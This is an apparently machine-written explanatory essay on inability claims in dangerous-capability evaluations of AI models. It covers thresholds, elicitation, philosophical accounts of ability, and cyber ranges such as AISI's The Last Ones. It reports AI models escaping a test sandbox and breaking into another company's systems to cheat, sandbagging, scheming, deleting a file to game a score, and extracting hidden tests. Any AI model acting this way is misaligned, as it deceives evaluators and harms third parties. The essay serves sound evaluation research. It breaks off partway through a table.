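# Success thresholds and counterfactual conditions in dangerous-capability evaluations of AI models

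## Claims that a model cannot do something dangerous

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks, designing weapons or manipulating people. A large model acquires its abilities by training on huge quantities of text and other data, so its developers have to test it to find out what it can do. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, warned that developers could produce models with skills in deception, cyberattack or weapons design without intending to.

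The result that developers and regulators most want from such a test is often an inability claim, a finding that the model cannot do something dangerous. Such a claim has no definite meaning until someone supplies the many details it leaves out, even though it sounds like a plain statement of fact.

Suppose two teams test whether the same model can break into a practice network of several machines. An attempt succeeds if the model obtains a file on the best-protected machine. Team A gives the model a written description of the network but no tools, so the model has to write the whole attack in advance as a script, which the testers run. All ten attempts fail. Team B gives the model a command line and a network scanner, so it can base each step on the result of the last, and three of 100 attempts succeed.

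Suppose Team A reports that a model cannot carry out an intrusion, and Team B reports that it can. Both reports are fair, because they describe different conditions of use. Team A's result applies to someone who will only use the model a few times through a chat window, and Team B's applies to someone worried about an attacker who can connect the model to ordinary hacking tools and leave it running overnight. The reports contradict each other only because each team left those conditions out of its conclusion.

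The figures do not show that the tools made the difference. If the model's true success rate were 3% in both set-ups, Team A would still see ten failures in a row about 74% of the time (0.97^10). The risk from a 3% success rate also depends on how many times an attacker can try. An attacker who can make a hundred independent attempts has about a 95% chance of getting the file at least once, while one whose first failure would alert the police has a 3% chance.

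### Who tests, and what depends on the result

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) defines an evaluation as an assessment of an AI system's output in a given context and under given constraints, usually for some purpose. Developers evaluate their own models, and Shevlane and colleagues consider this irreplaceable because a company's researchers know the model's design and have fuller access to it than outsiders. They also want outside researchers to have access, and independent auditors to judge whether a model is safe to release. Governments have set up testing bodies too. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute reported in May 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks that leading models can complete unaided had been doubling every few months, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (Center for Strategic and International Studies,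 2026).

Worrying evaluation results can lead a developer to delay or pause training, hold back a release, restrict access to the model or tighten the security around it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, finds that companies and governments partly rely on such evaluations for highly consequential release decisions. During 2025 several companies put extra safeguards on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This is a weaker finding than showing that the models would help.

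These claims also matter to regulators. Under the timetable in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission could, from 2 August 2026, request information about a model, demand access to it or recall it. Gekker and colleagues point out that missing a capability can lead to the release of a dangerous model, while an over-strict test holds back a useful one and makes people less likely to trust tests when the danger is real.

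### Ability, tendency and the person at the keyboard

AI testers use a fairly simple notion of what a model "can" do, though philosophers dispute what the word means even for people. Bengio and colleagues define capabilities as the tasks or functions that a person or a system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". They distinguish capabilities from propensities, the ways a model tends to behave. Shevlane and colleagues base their scheme on the same distinction, with one set of tests for whether a model could cause extreme harm and another for whether it would.

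A model that refuses every request for malicious code may still write excellent malicious code once somebody finds a wording that gets past the refusal. Refusals show a tendency, so a claim of inability has to hold even if the model is willing. According to *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), the argument must show that the model would fail at the dangerous action even if it had every motive to carry it out and faced no outside obstacle.

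A single incident can show both capability and tendency. In July 2026, according to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its own cyber evaluations had escaped their isolated test environment, exploited a previously unknown software flaw and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. The models had the skill to break into another company's systems and also showed a tendency to go outside the test.

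It also matters whose ability is measured. Team B measured what the model did alone. For many harms that is the wrong measurement, because the model has no laboratory or hands and could contribute only by assisting a person. The relevant measure is uplift, the difference between what a person achieves with the model and what the same person could achieve without it. In an uplift study, some participants work with the model and others with, for instance, only the internet. CSIS reports one in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also reports a laboratory trial with 153 participants in which models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed a multi-stage task. The two results are compatible because writing a protocol is a different task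 from carrying one out.

A model can fail a task on its own and still provide uplift to a person attempting it. Gekker and colleagues describe a system that gets 90% of a procedure right but fails at the last step. The system scores zero, but it greatly helps a person who can supply that step.

### What a complete inability claim states

A claim that a model cannot do something dangerous should state every respect in which the two intrusion tests differed, and several in which they might have. Most of these details follow from a threat model, which describes who would cause the harm, by what steps and with what resources. Gekker and colleagues recommend first settling which decision the test will serve, then describing the threat, then identifying the capabilities that would make a critical difference to the attacker, and only then setting the level at which a capability counts as dangerous.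 They want experts to agree on that level while designing the test, because a dispute about it does far more damage once the results are in. A complete claim states seven things.

1. *The model version.* Developers go on changing a model after release, and they may also hold a helpful-only version, which they have trained to follow instructions without refusing harmful ones. A failure by one version is weak evidence about another, so the claim has to name the one that the testers used.

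2. *The task and the success criterion.* Nobody can let an amateur build a biological weapon to see whether the model helps, so testers use a proxy task, a safe task that stands in for the dangerous one; *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of a multiple-choice test on how to synthesise a pathogen. The success criterion is the rule that decides whether a single attempt counts. If Team B had required the model to take the file without setting off an alarm, its three successes might have become none.

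3. *The success rate and the confidence.* "Cannot" needs a number, the success-rate threshold, at or above which the testers will treat the model as able to do the task. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* offers a strict one: 99% confidence that the model succeeds in fewer than 0.1% of attempts on each task. Team A's ten failures are far weaker evidence, since at 95% confidence they exclude only success rates above about 26%.

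4. *Elicitation and fine-tuning.* Elicitation is the effort that testers make to get a model's best performance, through better prompts, more computing time, tools or a scaffold (software around the model that lets it use tools, keep notes and act over many steps). Fine-tuning, a round of further training on chosen examples, can raise performance again. Developers who sign the European Union's Code of Practice, a voluntary route to compliance with its AI Act, must match the capabilities of likely misusers in their elicitation, as the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the rule.

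5. *The actor and their resources.* Gekker and colleagues work through the case of a software developer who has a job at a piece of critical infrastructure and turns against it. Such a person can already program and already knows the site, so a model's help with either adds little, whereas help in moving unnoticed from machine to machine adds a lot. The same model may be a minor convenience to an expert team and a large step up for a novice, or the reverse.

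6. *The counterfactual baseline.* This is what the same person could achieve without the model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes public documents, search engines and ordinary software as the comparison, and complains that leading companies test for such an advantage with incompatible tasks and criteria. If a free program already takes the file in 3% of attempts, Team B's three successes give an attacker little that is new.

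7. *The period of validity.* A better scaffold next spring may succeed where this year's failed, with no change to the model. The claim therefore needs an expiry date or a list of events that end it. Signatories of the Code, whose text stands in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, commit to a full risk assessment before they place a model on the market and to another whenever specified conditions arise.

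If Team B tested a helpful-only version of the model without fine-tuning, it could claim with 95% confidence that version 4.1, in that form and with a command line and a scanner, takes the file from the practice network in fewer than 10% of attempts. The claim would concern a lone programmer who takes the file in about 3% of attempts using free software and no model. It would expire after six months or when the developer changes the model.

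That is an inability claim with a threshold of 10%, and it still holds despite three successes. Team A had no successes, but it could not make this claim even for its own set-up, because ten attempts are too few to rule out a 10% success rate.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), an outside review of a safety argument by Google DeepMind, found that the headline claim was broader than the evidence. The company had considered only severe harm through scheming (a model's covert pursuit of aims that its developers did not intend) in one setting inside the company. The headline claim was that the model could not cause severe harm even if misaligned, with no mention of scheming or the setting. The reviewers recommended either narrowing the claim or adding arguments that covered the other routes to harm.

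### Why inability is harder to show than ability

One success is enough to show that a model can do something. Once Team B's model has taken the file, later failures don't change the fact that it can do so under those conditions. A claim that a model cannot do something also covers attempts nobody made, such as an eleventh run or a run with a prompt no one thought of or a tool no one connected. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound, because there is no principled way to tell whether testers have elicited everything the model can do.

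They cite a real case like that of the two teams. On CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests, GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, flaws in which a program writes data past the end of its allotted memory. When Google's Project Naptime put the same model in a new scaffold, the model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several attempts. The způsob of testing had therefore made the model look less capable than it was.

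Successes can also mislead. Gekker and colleagues mention a security puzzle on which a model wrote out a command and the output it should produce, including the correct answer, without accessing the file. The puzzle had been in the training data. Testers can catch that kind of error by reading the record of one attempt, but when they miss a capability, they have no successful attempt to read.

A model can fail a test because it is sandbagging, or performing below its real ability. Bengio and colleagues note that experimenters have observed this. A model's surroundings can also make up for an ability it lacks. Google DeepMind argued that a model could not cause the harm if it lacked either stealth or situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances). The outside reviewers objected that a model with stealth alone could still do severe harm, because its input might contain the information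 it was missing. They held that the developer has to show that both abilities are absent.

A common remedy for these problems is a safety margin, a gap between the capability level testers observed and the level that would be dangerous. *Safety Cases* (2024) acknowledges that a model as weak as GPT-2, from 2019, is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but it still asks for a large margin because later scaffolds might make a system dangerous after its release. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) likewise recommends that policymakers treat results as lower bounds and keep conservative margins. This advice is sound, but it doesn't specify how large the margin should be. A margin wide enough to cover the jump from 5% to 71% would have been enormous, and probably no one would have chosen it beforehand.

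Barnett and Thiergart allow that tests could support such a claim in one case, when the harm would come from people using the model. Testers then don't have to find everything the model could ever do, only to be better at drawing out dangerous performance than the attackers the claim concerns. Access to helpful-only versions and fine-tuning gives them an advantage, but Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current tests achieve even this. Testers can reasonably hope to outdo a lone programmer, though perhaps not a state's intelligence service, and once a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) are public, attackers have much the same advantages as testers. If the model acts on its own, testers can't limit their search this way, because the model might use abilities that no human tester managed to bring out.

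## What it means to say that a system can do something

Team A and Team B could both be right about the same model because each used "can" to mean "can under our test conditions." People also use "can" relative to particular conditions when they talk about each other, and philosophers have argued for more than a century over what has to be true for a person to be able to do something. Each theory of what "can" means also determines what a claim of "cannot" rules out.

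### General and specific ability

Philosophers distinguish between general and specific abilities. A person can have the general ability to do something without being in a position to do it now, but has the specific ability only when everything the action needs is in place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) illustrates this with two equally well-trained tennis players. One is standing at the service line with a racquet and ball, so she has both the general and the specific ability to serve. The other is miles from any court and has only the general ability.

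A general ability can still be narrow. Some players can serve only in still air on a well-kept court. They still have that ability on a windy day, but the philosopher Simon Kittle calls it local rather than global because they can use it in only a few circumstances. Speakers often leave such limits unstated. In another of Kittle's examples, a woman asks her brother whether their frail father can walk to the car. She means fifty metres of flat driveway, so her brother can say yes without contradicting a doctor who says their father can't walk far.

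Anyone who rolls a six with a fair die was, in a weak sense, able to roll a six. A stronger sense of "able" requires some control over the result, and control comes in degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a recent objection to the idea that "able" has this stronger sense.

A claim that an AI model can't do something is normally about a general ability, because it has to cover future uses. Team A gave the model no tools, so it tested a very local ability, namely whether the model could do the task without them.

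### Succeeding if one tries

The best-known theory, the simple conditional analysis, holds that a person can do something if and only if they would do it if they tried. G. E. Moore gave an early version in 1912, using "chose" instead of "tried" (Jaster, *Agents' Abilities*, 2020). Moore wanted to show that people could have acted otherwise even if earlier events determined everything they did. The analysis explains how people can have abilities they aren't using. It also distinguishes refusal from inability, since a guest who declines to sing might sing well if they tried.

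The analysis doesn't account well for ordinary failure. When a good golfer tries an easy putt and misses, the analysis implies that she couldn't have made it.

Keith Lehrer and Roderick Chisholm raised a more damaging objection in the 1960s. Larry has a pathological aversion to red sweets, so he can't bring himself to try to take one from a bowl. If he tried, he would succeed. The analysis therefore implies that Larry can take a red sweet, but he can't, because his aversion prevents him from trying.

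Some philosophers treat abilities as dispositions, like sugar's disposition to dissolve in water. As Vetter and Jaster (2017) describe this view in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, a person can do something if and only if they are disposed to do it when they try. Vetter and Jaster find that some of the old problems return. One advantage of the view is that a disposition can persist when something stops it from showing, as a fragile vase is still fragile inside its packing.

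### Possibility among selected circumstances

David Lewis and the linguist Angelika Kratzer started from the word "can" in general, which seems to express possibility. In their view, a person can do something if and only if they do it in at least one possible situation that fits a certain set of facts, and the context of the conversation determines which facts. This accounts well for the shift in meaning between the brother, who keeps the flat driveway fixed when he answers, and the doctor, who doesn't.

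Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, argue that possibility is too weak a condition for ability. Susie, a small child who hardly ever hits the dartboard, announces that she can hit the bullseye on this throw. The possibility view makes her statement true because a lucky hit is possible, but few listeners would accept the statement. Counting only normal situations doesn't help, because it would be at least as abnormal for Susie to say "The world is everything that is the case" as to hit the bullseye, and she certainly can say that. The conditional analysis handles both cases better, because Susie would say the sentence if she tried, but we can't be sure she would hit the bullseye if she tried.

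Santorio's *Ability Modals as Causal Modals* retells another case against the possibility view, which Anthony Kenny devised. Clem always hits the dartboard but has no control over where. She is able to hit the top half or the bottom half, but she isn't able to hit the top half, nor is she able to hit the bottom half. If ability were only possibility, this couldn't happen, because whenever "A or B" is possible, at least one of A and B is possible.

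Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan's own theory combines the two approaches. A person can do something if and only if some action is practically available to them and they would do that thing if they tried that action. An action is typically available to someone who could reasonably decide in favour of it, given the goal. The availability condition is meant to handle Larry's case. If his phobia prevents him from even considering taking a sweet, that action isn't available to him, and the theory correctly implies that he can't take one.

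Kittle replies that Larry might not know about his phobia. He could then deliberate, decide to take a red sweet, and find that he can't reach for it. The theory would wrongly imply that he can take one. Kittle also considers the theory circular. Philosophers who define ability through trying usually treat trying as acting, described in a way that leaves success open. Asking which actions Larry can try then amounts to asking what he can do, which the theory was supposed to explain. Circularity is a serious fault in a definition, but it matters less in a rule for running tests, provided testers have some independent way of recognising an attempt.

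Kittle also objects to the idea that a general ability is whatever a person can do in normal conditions. Suppose Mary can memorise a shuffled pack of cards only while listening to heavy metal, and Marty only while listening to classical music. Both have the ability, but no single list of normal conditions fits them both. Similarly, one AI model may need a style of prompt that makes another perform worse.

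### Success in a sufficient share of situations

Jaster rejects both the conditional and the possibility views. On her account, an agent has an ability if she succeeds in a sufficient proportion of the relevant possible situations. The golfer can make the putt because she makes it in most of them, while one lucky throw isn't enough to give Susie the ability. The account allows for degrees of ability because the proportion can vary, and context can affect how large a proportion is sufficient.

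This theory is the closest of the philosophical theories to what testers do when they run a model a hundred times and count the successes. But there are infinitely many possible situations, and the proportion of successes depends on how much weight each kind gets. Testers set those weights when they choose the tasks and settings. Team B's 3% success rate comes from runs on one practice network with one scanner, and an attacker may use the model in quite different ways.

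### An analysis for AI models

The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin have adapted the conditional analysis to machine-learning models. They don't assume that a model is an agent, and ordinary speech doesn't limit abilities to agents. Santorio points out that people describe steel as able to withstand a pressure of 100 tons.

Harding and Sharadin say that anyone testing for a capability must specify a supply of queries, which are particular occasions for showing it, and a success criterion for each query. For adding two-digit numbers, a query is a pair such as 23 and 34, and the model succeeds if its output matches the sum. A prompt has to turn the pair into a text input such as "What is 23 + 34?", and different prompts can produce very different results.

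They identify a language model with its central mathematical function, which takes a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token that could come next. The background conditions are everything else, including the prompt, the software that cuts text into tokens, the rule for choosing a token from the scores, and any tools. They regard this boundary as a convention. If testers hold some feature fixed in every test, it makes sense to count it as part of the model, and a sufficiently complex scaffold creates a new model.

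The convention for whether a scaffold counts as part of the system affects claims that a model can't do something. GPT-4 Turbo improved in Project Naptime's scaffold, and one can describe this as the same model doing better in better conditions or as a new system doing what the old one couldn't. A developer who prefers the second description can keep saying that the original model lacks the skill, so developers have to state which scaffolds such a claim covers.

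The crudest test queries the model once, under one set of conditions, and treats the result as final. It fails to meet three requirements that Harding and Sharadin set out.

*Reliability.* A model that ignores its input and chooses every token at random has some chance of producing any text, including a correct sum or working attack code. If it had a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and each answer were one token long, its probability of getting a hundred sums in a row right would be about 1 in 10^470. One correct answer from this model is not evidence that it can add, so repeated success has to count for more than a single success. A single failure is also weak evidence. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) points out that a model may fail one item because of ambiguous wording or a fault in the software that reads its answer, and defines capability as a stable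 pattern of performance over groups of similar items.

Competence is different from performance. An expert who can tell Ming vases from forgeries performs worse in a badly lit room, but she doesn't lose her competence. Models often do better when the prompt includes worked examples or asks for step-by-step reasoning. Some also answer harmful requests after a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round their refusals. Harding and Sharadin think that in these cases the capability stays the same and only the method of drawing it out changes.

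Success at a task shows an ability only if it is not a coincidence. Someone might correctly separate genuine vases from forgeries because he has memorised their labels, or because the forgeries happen to be in worse condition. BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether one statement follows from another, largely by using shortcuts such as checking how many words the statements shared. It did worse when researchers wrote examples on which the shortcuts gave wrong answers.

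Harding and Sharadin believe that most practitioners already work with a simple definition, on which a model can do a task if there is some set of background conditions in which it does the task reliably. That definition meets the first two requirements but lets coincidences through. They therefore add a condition about trying:

A model can do a task if and only if there is some set of background conditions under which, reliably across queries, the model succeeds if the best explanation of its output is that it aims at the task.

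### Testing whether a model is trying

"Trying" here is only shorthand for the clause about the best explanation. To test whether a model is trying to do a task, the tester makes small changes to the input. If it is, its output should change when the edit matters to the task and otherwise stay the same.

Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If the tester changes 23 to 24, the answer should become 58. If the tester instead rewords the original question as "the sum of 23 and 34", the answer should still be 57. A model that passes both checks counts as trying to add.

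Suppose a prompt tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 + 34. The model's answer is correct, but it would still be 57 if 23 were changed to 24, so the model is only repeating a number. If the prompt instead asked for a random number between 50 and 60, the model might produce 57 by luck. Replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" would then probably change the answer, although the sum is the same.

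A model can try to do a task and fail. A model that adds each column but doesn't carry would answer 52 instead of 62 for 27 + 35. It would still pass the test of trying, because its answers would change with the numbers and stay the same when the question was reworded.

Harding and Sharadin admit that the test has limits. In translation, for instance, almost any change to the input changes the task. The test also can't separate two capabilities that always produce the same behaviour, and they expect testers will sometimes have to examine a model's internal workings. Long, open-ended tasks are also difficult to test, because two of Team B's runs with identical prompts could contain quite different commands, so the tester can't just check whether the output stayed the same. Someone would have to judge whether both runs were attempts to take the file, and that judgement is harder to standardise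 than a comparison of two numbers.

Their full protocol has five steps:

1. Decide how to test the task, and generate many queries.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, and carry out steps 3 and 4 for each set.
3. Run every query through the model under those conditions.
4. Apply a test of trying, chosen in advance, to every output, and discard the outputs that fail it.
5. If there is a set of conditions in which the model reliably succeeds on the remaining queries, conclude that it can do the task. If there is no such set, conclude that it can't.

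The random model's answers change whenever the wording does, so step 4 discards nearly all of them, including those that are correct by luck. Step 4 also changes how refusals count. Suppose testers ask a model to exploit 100 different software flaws, and it refuses 90 times, tries ten times and succeeds four times. Its raw success rate is 4%, but it succeeded in 40% of its attempts. If it had refused all 100 requests, the testers would have learned nothing about its skill. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model attempts only a narrow range of queries, and ten attempts would be weak evidence for any conclusion.

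### A model behind a perfect content filter

Developers often place a content filter between a model and its users to block harmful outputs, though real filters let some through. Harding and Sharadin imagine a perfect filter, which stops the harmful output whenever the model is about to produce it, and ask whether the model can still do the harmful thing.

They answer that the model keeps its general ability to do the task but lacks the specific ability to do it in that deployment. The combined system of model and filter can't do it at all. In dispositional terms, the filter masks the model's ability, just as bubble wrap around a vase stops someone who can break vases from breaking that one, without making them any weaker.

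For safety purposes, it seems right to say that a model can do a task even if a filter blocks it, because a filter is easier to remove than a skill. Someone who stole the model's weights could run them without the filter. A developer therefore needs evidence about the filter to claim that its product cannot do the task, and tests with the filter off to claim that the model itself cannot.

The analysis is harder to apply to refusal training. Suppose the training worked so well that no prompt could get the model to try to produce hate speech. Harding and Sharadin are inclined to say that the training had removed the ability. Yet their definition may imply that the ability remains, since the model might well succeed if it tried. Larry's case raises the same problem. They suggest borrowing the requirement of practical availability and measuring it by how likely the model is to produce text that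 counts as carrying out the action. For models, this partly answers Kittle's charge of circularity, because testers can estimate the probability of an output without first deciding what the model can do. The measure doesn't establish what would happen after further training, which they treat as producing a different model.

### From "can" to "cannot"

Under this definition, "the model can do the task" means that the model reliably passes the conditional test under at least one suitable set of background conditions, so "the model cannot do the task" means that it does not reliably pass under any suitable set.

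The protocol examines several sets, and reliable success with any one of them is enough for the positive conclusion. If none gives reliable success, the testers know only that R(B) is false for the sets they tried, but step 5 allows a conclusion about all sets, including untested ones. Six settings with ten options each make a million combinations, and the number of possible prompts is vastly greater. Barnett and Thiergart's claim that tests give only a lower bound on capability reflects this gap between the tested sets and all possible sets.

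Testers can narrow the gap by making a more limited claim. Harding and Sharadin allow for claims about a particular deployment, in which the tester states which conditions are fixed and which can vary. Someone who uses a model through a website can usually change only the prompt, so a claim about that person needn't cover other sampling rules or scaffolds. Testers still can't try every prompt, but they know that prompts are what they need to search. If the claim is about someone who has the weights, almost every condition can vary.

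Even then, the claim is about the model by itself. Harding and Sharadin leave to other work the question of what people can do with a model's help.

The requirement of non-coincidence can also mislead safety testers. It stops them from crediting a model with skill it doesn't have, but working attack code is just as useful to an attacker whether it came from skill or from memory. In Harding and Sharadin's terms, a model that recites its training data may lack the general ability to do a task but still have the specific ability to do it in a deployment where it meets only problems it has memorised. Testers looking for danger should therefore count any success that would recur in real use. They can discard the recited answer to Gekker and colleagues' security puzzle, since reciting it gave the model no access to the file.

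Harding and Sharadin conclude that the threshold for "reliably" depends on the capability, and they don't propose a figure. They concede that for some harmful capabilities, such as producing hate speech, people may be concerned if there is any situation at all in which the model does such a thing. The threshold matters for claims that a model can't do something, because if "reliably" meant at least half the time, Team B's model would count as unable to take a file that it took three times.

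Ordinary speakers don't use "unable" that way. In Santorio's example, it sounds contradictory to say that Susie is unable to hit the dartboard on this throw but will hit it by luck. A lucky hit shows that it was wrong to call her unable, even though it doesn't show that she is able to hit the board. So in some cases neither "able" nor "unable" is correct.

He explains the asymmetry in terms of causes. When people say someone can do something, they presuppose that if the person does it, some state of that person is enough to bring it about in favourable circumstances. An expert's intention to throw is enough to hit the target, whereas Susie also needs luck. When people say someone is unable to do something, the presupposition adds nothing, and they mean only that the person succeeds in none of the relevant possibilities. Calling someone "unable" is therefore a much stronger claim than calling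 them "not reliably able".

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes a similar gap for language models, using two thresholds for the probability of a correct answer. Success is effectively impossible below the lower threshold, which is barely above zero, and the model solves the task reliably above the higher one. Team B's model, at 3%, would most naturally fall between them. A company that wants to sell the model as an automated security tester should care about the higher threshold, while one that wants to claim the model can't break into networks needs evidence about the lower threshold, because an attacker may be able to keep trying.

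## Choosing the tasks and defining success

Team B's 3% success rate is for breaking into a practice network. A company can use that rate to judge its own risk only if it knows how breaking into the practice network relates to breaking into its own. That relation depends on how the testers chose the task.

### From a threat model to a scored task

Testers start by listing the steps the harm requires. In a scenario from Gekker and colleagues, a rogue software developer working at a piece of critical infrastructure has to find the machines that matter, move to them from his own, get past the security software and run something destructive.

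Next they look for the steps that limit him, where a model's help would remove a bottleneck, do the hardest part of the work or let him operate on a much larger scale. This insider's limiting step is moving between machines while still running malicious code. Other actors would face different limits. CSIS notes that a model may explain uranium enrichment without supplying any centrifuges. An ordinary person without them can't build a bomb however good the explanation is, but a state with factories and few specialists might gain a lot from it.

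The testers then build a proxy task for each limiting step. In the developer's case, this could be a sealed network of dummy servers running the security products that real sites have to use.

Evaluators also write the success criterion before any model attempts the task. Gekker and colleagues suggest counting a model as dangerous if it succeeds 10% of the time at writing code that moves through the network and does damage, such as wiping a server. They would also consider whether the code evades standard security software, because code that such software stops would probably do no harm on a monitored network.

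A criterion can have loopholes, so Gekker and colleagues want testers to work out every kind of output that would satisfy it and check that none is easier to produce than the intended one. They cite a debugging task that scored a model on whether its output matched the contents of a file. The model deleted the file, produced no output and got a nearly perfect score.

A model's failure at one step can be enough to support an inability claim about the whole harm, because an attack fails if any necessary step fails. This holds only if every route to the harm includes that step and the attacker has no other way to complete it. For example, if an attacker could move between machines either by exploiting software flaws or by using a colleague's password, he could still use the password when the model failed to exploit the flaws.

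### What a failure or a success supports

A proxy task is almost never exactly as hard as the real one. Someone who can't swim a length of a pool can't swim the English Channel, but swimming a length doesn't show that she could. Failure at a proxy supports a claim that a model can't do the real task only if a model that could do the real task could also do the proxy. This holds when the proxy is no harder than the real task, or when it tests something the real task requires. Success supports a claim of danger only if a model that could do the proxy could also do the real task.

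A proxy task that is harder than the real one gives false reassurance. Testers often cut off internet access for safety, though real attackers usually have it. A model that fails offline because it doesn't know how some piece of software works might succeed if it could read the manual.

A proxy that is too easy, or that tests the wrong skill, gives a false alarm. Many cyber tests come from capture-the-flag contests, in which entrants solve security puzzles to find a hidden piece of text. Gekker and colleagues found that one contest popular with AI testers includes puzzles with little connection to security, such as finding a path through a maze, which a model can solve without any dangerous skill.

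Testers need to know how hard a task is for a model, and its difficulty for people is an imperfect guide. Some test designers rate a puzzle by how long the fastest human team took, but a team may have spent most of that time waiting for a program to try every possible key. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also rates its tasks by human working time, but acknowledges in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly and have little trouble with others that people find hard. Testers therefore can't assume that a task that is easier than the real attack for a person is also easier for a model.

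### A 32-step attack, with full and partial credit

AISI's best-known cyber test is The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. It must explore the network, exploit flaws, steal login details, move between machines and work out how unfamiliar programs function. The attack has 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones for scoring. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

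In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and never finished. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, which it did in three of its ten runs. In May, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished in three of ten runs, up from two in the earlier AISI results that Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) covered. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten.

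If only complete runs count, Opus 4.6 scores zero, the same as a model that fails at the first step. With partial credit for completing 16 of the 32 steps, it scores 50%. Which score to use depends on the threat model. If the concern is a model acting alone, only complete runs count, because an attack that stops halfway steals nothing from the database. If the concern is a model helping a person, those 16 steps might include most of what the person couldn't do alone, or none of it. Partial credit weights every step equally, so a score of 50% doesn't mean the model poses half the danger of one that completes the attack.

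Averages can also hide differences between a model's runs. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, but three of its ten runs completed all 32, so the other seven must have averaged about 18, not far above Opus 4.6. The two models differed mainly in those three complete runs. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested leading systems on other simulated networks and also found that results varied greatly from run to run. The systems completed a fair share of the attack tasks but struggled with long chains of steps after breaking in.

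Partial credit is useful as a warning even when only complete runs would do harm, because a developer that wants a safety margin has to know how close failed runs came to succeeding. On The Last Ones, counting only complete runs would have given every model a zero until April 2026 and hidden that Opus 4.6 was getting halfway.

Step counts don't measure a model's ability at later steps if it gets stuck at an early one. AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on industrial control equipment. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the network, and AISI warned that the failure didn't necessarily show weakness at attacking industrial systems. A month later, the newer version completed the whole range in three of ten runs. To test a later step directly, testers can start some runs with the earlier steps already done.

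The Last Ones lacks the active defenders and defensive tools that help protect a real company, and a model faces no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable networks once given access. It couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

The Last Ones is an easier range than a well-defended network, so failures on it would have been informative. OpenAI defines its Critical level for cyber capability partly as the ability to carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal. A model that couldn't finish the range, even with testers trying hard to help it, would probably fall short of that level, though a model that finishes might also fall short.

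### A harder network

AISI later built a range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, while an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

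A model succeeded only if it recovered the scrambled form of one administrator's password, which would give it control of the research department's Windows machines. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways the task was easier than a real attack. Security software ran automatically, but no person or AI system responded to the intrusion. AISI had also switched off one set of Windows protections because it worked badly in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines.

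In other ways the network may be more secure than many companies' networks, according to Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also cautions that the result is no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

Zero Energy is too easy to show that the Astra models could defeat an alert defender. It is also too hard for GPT-5.6 Sol's failures to show that an ordinary company is safe from that model. Those failures do support the narrower claim that networks as well secured as this one are safe from it, particularly since the router mistake should have helped the model. AISI plans to run the next version from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside, which would measure getting in and moving around separately.

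### How to score a run in which the model cheats

The scoring rule can affect the result as much as the task does. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same scaffold.

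METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using methods that the task forbids, in place of solving the task as intended. In one task GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
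|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
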